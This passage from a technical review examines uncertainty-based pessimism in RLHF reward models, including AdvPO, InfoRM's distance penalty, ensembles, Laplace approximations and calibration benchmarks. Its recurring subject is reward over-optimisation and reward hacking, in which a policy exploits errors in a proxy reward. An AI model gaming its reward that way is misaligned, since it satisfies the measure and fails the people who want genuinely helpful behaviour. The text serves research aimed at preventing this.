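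However, Zhang and colleagues used different rules to choose the final PPO and AdvPO models. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Some of AdvPO's gain may therefore come from stopping at a better time, which an engineer could also do with plain PPO and the same matrix.

### Distance from ordinary responses

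*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the features as well as the penalty. Its reward model, InfoRM, has an encoder that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers with random noise. Training favours encodings that predict the preference labels and penalises those that retain other information about the response. A small multilayer network then turns the encoding h into a reward.

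The penalty, called IBL, is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

√((h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m)),

where m and S are the mean and covariance of h over responses from the model before reinforcement learning. That model has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. S has no ridge term. If the encodings include the encoder's noise, the noise variance adds to the diagonal of S and does much the same job. Miao and colleagues chose the penalty weight from a grid, and 0.1 worked best.

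The tests used four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the four test sets, only HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless come from the same source as the training comparisons. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, as judged by GPT-4, for InfoRM with the penalty against InfoRM without it.

| Language model | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
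| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 3.9 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

The IBL penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some over-optimisation. IBL's advantage over InfoRM with a tuned KL penalty was instead larger on HH-Helpful (34 to 46 points) than on HH-Harmless (4 to 6 points). When Miao and colleagues trained on two helpful prompts for every harmless one, which lowers the risk of over-optimisation, IBL's advantage over InfoRM alone shrank to 2.3 points on HH-Helpful and 8.7 on HH-Harmless.

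The full method also beat ordinary reward models and three kinds of ensemble. With Llama2-7B on HH-Helpful, it won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against the ordinary reward model and lost 10.9 per cent. The two methods differ in both features and penalty, so this result is little evidence of the penalty's own effect.

### Is the distance penalty pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that IBL is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence ellipsoid. They assume that the reward is linear in the features of a fixed encoder, and that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the SFT model, with features that average zero. The covariance matrix of the feature differences is then about 2S. Minimising the reward over the ellipsoid gives the estimated reward minus a multiple of the S⁻¹-weighted length of h, and centring h on m gives IBL.

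Their own experiments do not satisfy these assumptions. The reward is a nonlinear function of the encoding, and the encoder is trained on the same labels. The SFT models were trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, while the compared responses come from Anthropic's dataset and were generated by another language model.

Another, more basic reason independence fails is that both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a feature has a variance of 0.9 between prompts and 0.1 between responses to the same prompt. Its total variance is 1, so under independence its entry in the difference matrix would be 2. But the variation between prompts cancels in the difference, and the actual entry is 0.2. S therefore overstates the evidence in that direction tenfold.

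The derivation also moves the minimum inside the average over responses as if this didn't change the value, but penalising each response separately is more pessimistic. IBL is best understood as a penalty for unusual responses that has the same algebraic form as pessimism. It can work without measuring how well the labels determine the reward.

Miao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. The flagged responses were outliers in InfoRM's encoding, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to flagged responses. Zhang and colleagues had found that uncertainty from ordinary features rises with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Both findings can hold, because a measure can track a policy's overall drift without identifying which responses are bad.

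### Numerical labels and agents that act repeatedly

The theory fits more easily when annotators give numerical rewards. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an offline dataset in which the learner can buy reward labels for a few transitions. It fits the rewards by ridge regression, so the same λ appears in the estimator and in the matrix λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the labelled transitions. For k labels, noise scale R and a limit B on the length of the true parameter, the confidence radius is

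√λ·B + R·√(2 log(1/δ) + d·log(1 + k/λ)).

There is no curvature constant because a numerical label does not pass through a logistic curve. Single feature vectors are appropriate here, since each label measures one reward and fixes the zero point. With ten features, 10,000 labels, λ = B = 1, R = ½ and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 6, or 0.06 in the averaged convention. The smallest preference radius in the earlier ten-feature example was 0.25.

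Their method, SURE, labels uncertain transitions from which the agent can reach states with high value under the current policy. Labelling a transition reduces its squared uncertainty from u² to u²/(1 + u²), so with λ = 1 and a feature vector of length 1, the first label halves the squared uncertainty. With few labels, SURE performed nearly as well as learners given every reward label, across several tasks and offline algorithms. But the guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the result does not carry over to pairwise choices.

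*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences between trajectories and replaces the ellipsoid with an ensemble. It trains several reward networks on resampled data, and a value function for each. Where the value functions differ most, the learner uses a smaller discount factor, which gives future rewards less weight. They report strong performance on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, after as few as ten comparisons. Ten labels cannot determine the weights of a neural network, so the learner must be relying on the trajectories in the dataset and on how the networks generalise. The theory motivates the discount rule and the choice of informative comparisons, but both are heuristics, and good task performance does not show that a confidence set is valid.

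### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

Ensembles estimate uncertainty by the disagreement between reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the members are related to one formula,

−η·log E[exp(−r/η)],

where η is the KL coefficient and the average is over the possible rewards of one response. For large η this is the mean, and for small η it is the lowest reward. Stopping the expansion after the variance gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2η. If three models give rewards of 2, 2 and −1, the mean is 1, the minimum is −1, and the formula gives about 0 at η = 1. The formula still relies on the ensemble to represent the uncertainty correctly.

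Ensembles often fail in tests with neural reward models. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its errors. Choosing comparisons by that uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to all the members being built from the same language model. Other researchers got better results by varying the pretraining, but every member still shared some failures. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows in theory that averaging shrinks independent errors in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but does not reduce shared errors.

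Even a well-designed ensemble may not reproduce the ellipsoid's uncertainty. Some methods train several heads on the same features and penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights. For linear heads with squared loss and the same data, the disagreement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is proportional to λ/(μ + λ), where λ is now the strength of that penalty. The ellipsoid's uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(μ + λ). At μ = 9λ, the disagreement is a tenth of its value in a null direction (μ = 0), while the ellipsoid's uncertainty has fallen only to about a third. Resampling the data for each head would add some of the variation from label noise that is missing when all heads train on the same data.

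Laplace approximations are closer to the theory. They treat the weights as normally distributed around the estimate, with covariance (nH(θ̂) + κI)⁻¹, where H(θ̂) is the averaged, variance-weighted matrix and κ is the prior precision. This corresponds to adding a ridge of κ/n to H(θ̂). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the method to a reward head of about 512 parameters on a frozen network and uses the uncertainty to choose new comparisons.

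A 95 per cent interval for one reward extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. A 95 per cent confidence region for the whole 512-dimensional weight vector extends about 24 standard deviations in every direction. When a policy searches many responses for a high score, the multiplier should be closer to 24 than to 1.96.

The evidence is mixed on which parts of the network to include in the uncertainty estimate. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads, which suggests that last-layer uncertainty misses some errors. Yet AdvPO, which uses only the last layer, easily beat a LoRA ensemble. The two comparisons used different penalties, so they don't isolate the effect of including more layers.

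*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking when online training follows. Conservatism there means staying close to a reference policy, so the result is evidence against assuming that any cautious start is safe, but it does not directly test the ellipsoid.

### Helpful penalties and valid confidence sets

The tuned radius in AdvPO shows that a penalty can help even when its confidence set is far from valid. If b² = 15 were a true bound, the squared errors in the estimated reward gaps would sum to at most 30 over the training pairs, because the summed difference matrix is never more than twice M. The HH reward model was trained on about 153,000 pairs, so the root-mean-square error would be at most 0.014. In a linear model with evenly matched pairs and 4,096 features that the data cover well, label noise alone would cause an error of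 about 0.33. An error of 0.014 would be plausible with about seven such features.

The lemma is no more useful here. With L = B = C = 1, it gives a squared radius of about 370,000 on the summed scale. The rule λ = A/B² gives λ = 2.4, which is again larger than nearly every eigenvalue.

Smaller datasets have a more serious problem when there are nearly as many features as comparisons. If labels are coin flips and the feature differences are in general position, a linear model with d features has a 50% chance of fitting 2d labels perfectly, which is 8,192 comparisons for 4,096 features. When the fit is perfect, the maximum likelihood estimate lies at the norm bound, so its size reflects the chosen limit as much as the data.

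Training the features makes the matrix harder to interpret even with plenty of data. A network can learn a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the training pairs by memorising details. The feature differs in nearly every pair, so it has a large eigenvalue and appears well tested. On new responses it may measure something else, such as length. Zhang and colleagues allow for feature learning by assuming an infinitely wide network, which leaves an extra error term in their bound. They replace this term with a constant and drop it when comparing responses, although the actual error can differ between responses.

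If the true reward is not linear in the final features, there may be no true weight vector for the ellipsoid to contain. A gold model can still test the predicted interval directly, by counting how often the interval contains the gold reward gap between a policy's response and a reference response. The correlation Zhang and colleagues report is weaker evidence, because an interval can widen as the error grows and still be far too narrow.

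Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals that should become accurate as the data grow, and pick whichever of N responses has the highest lower end to its interval. Their model also lets annotators differ in how reliably they choose the better response. But the theory keeps d fixed while n grows and requires the data to test every direction, so it excludes the null directions where a learner most needs pessimism.

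*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closest to testing intervals on neural reward models. It compares ensembles and Bayesian methods and finds that model size and starting weights matter most. Much of the earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward prediction. The benchmark checks whether the predicted bounds on win rates are consistent with people's choices. If the lower bounds on a response's win rate average 60 per cent across a group of comparisons, but people choose that response in only 55 per cent of them, the error is 5 percentage points. Bounds of 0 and 100 per cent would produce no error, so the benchmark also measures how often a method is both confident and right.

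RewardUQ builds the confidence interval for a pair of responses from a separate interval for each response's reward. If two nearly identical responses each have a reward uncertain by ±1, the interval for the difference between their rewards is ±2, even though the errors almost cancel. An interval based on the difference between their features would be much narrower.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, consider confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks extremely difficult to construct. They instead penalise the value predicted under the fitted reward. They report improvements on summarisation, question answering and dialogue benchmarks, so a method can benefit from pessimism without a confidence set. Testing calibration on held-out comparisons can reveal a bad interval, but passing the test does not establish coverage for an optimised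 policy, whose responses may differ from any that the annotators compared.
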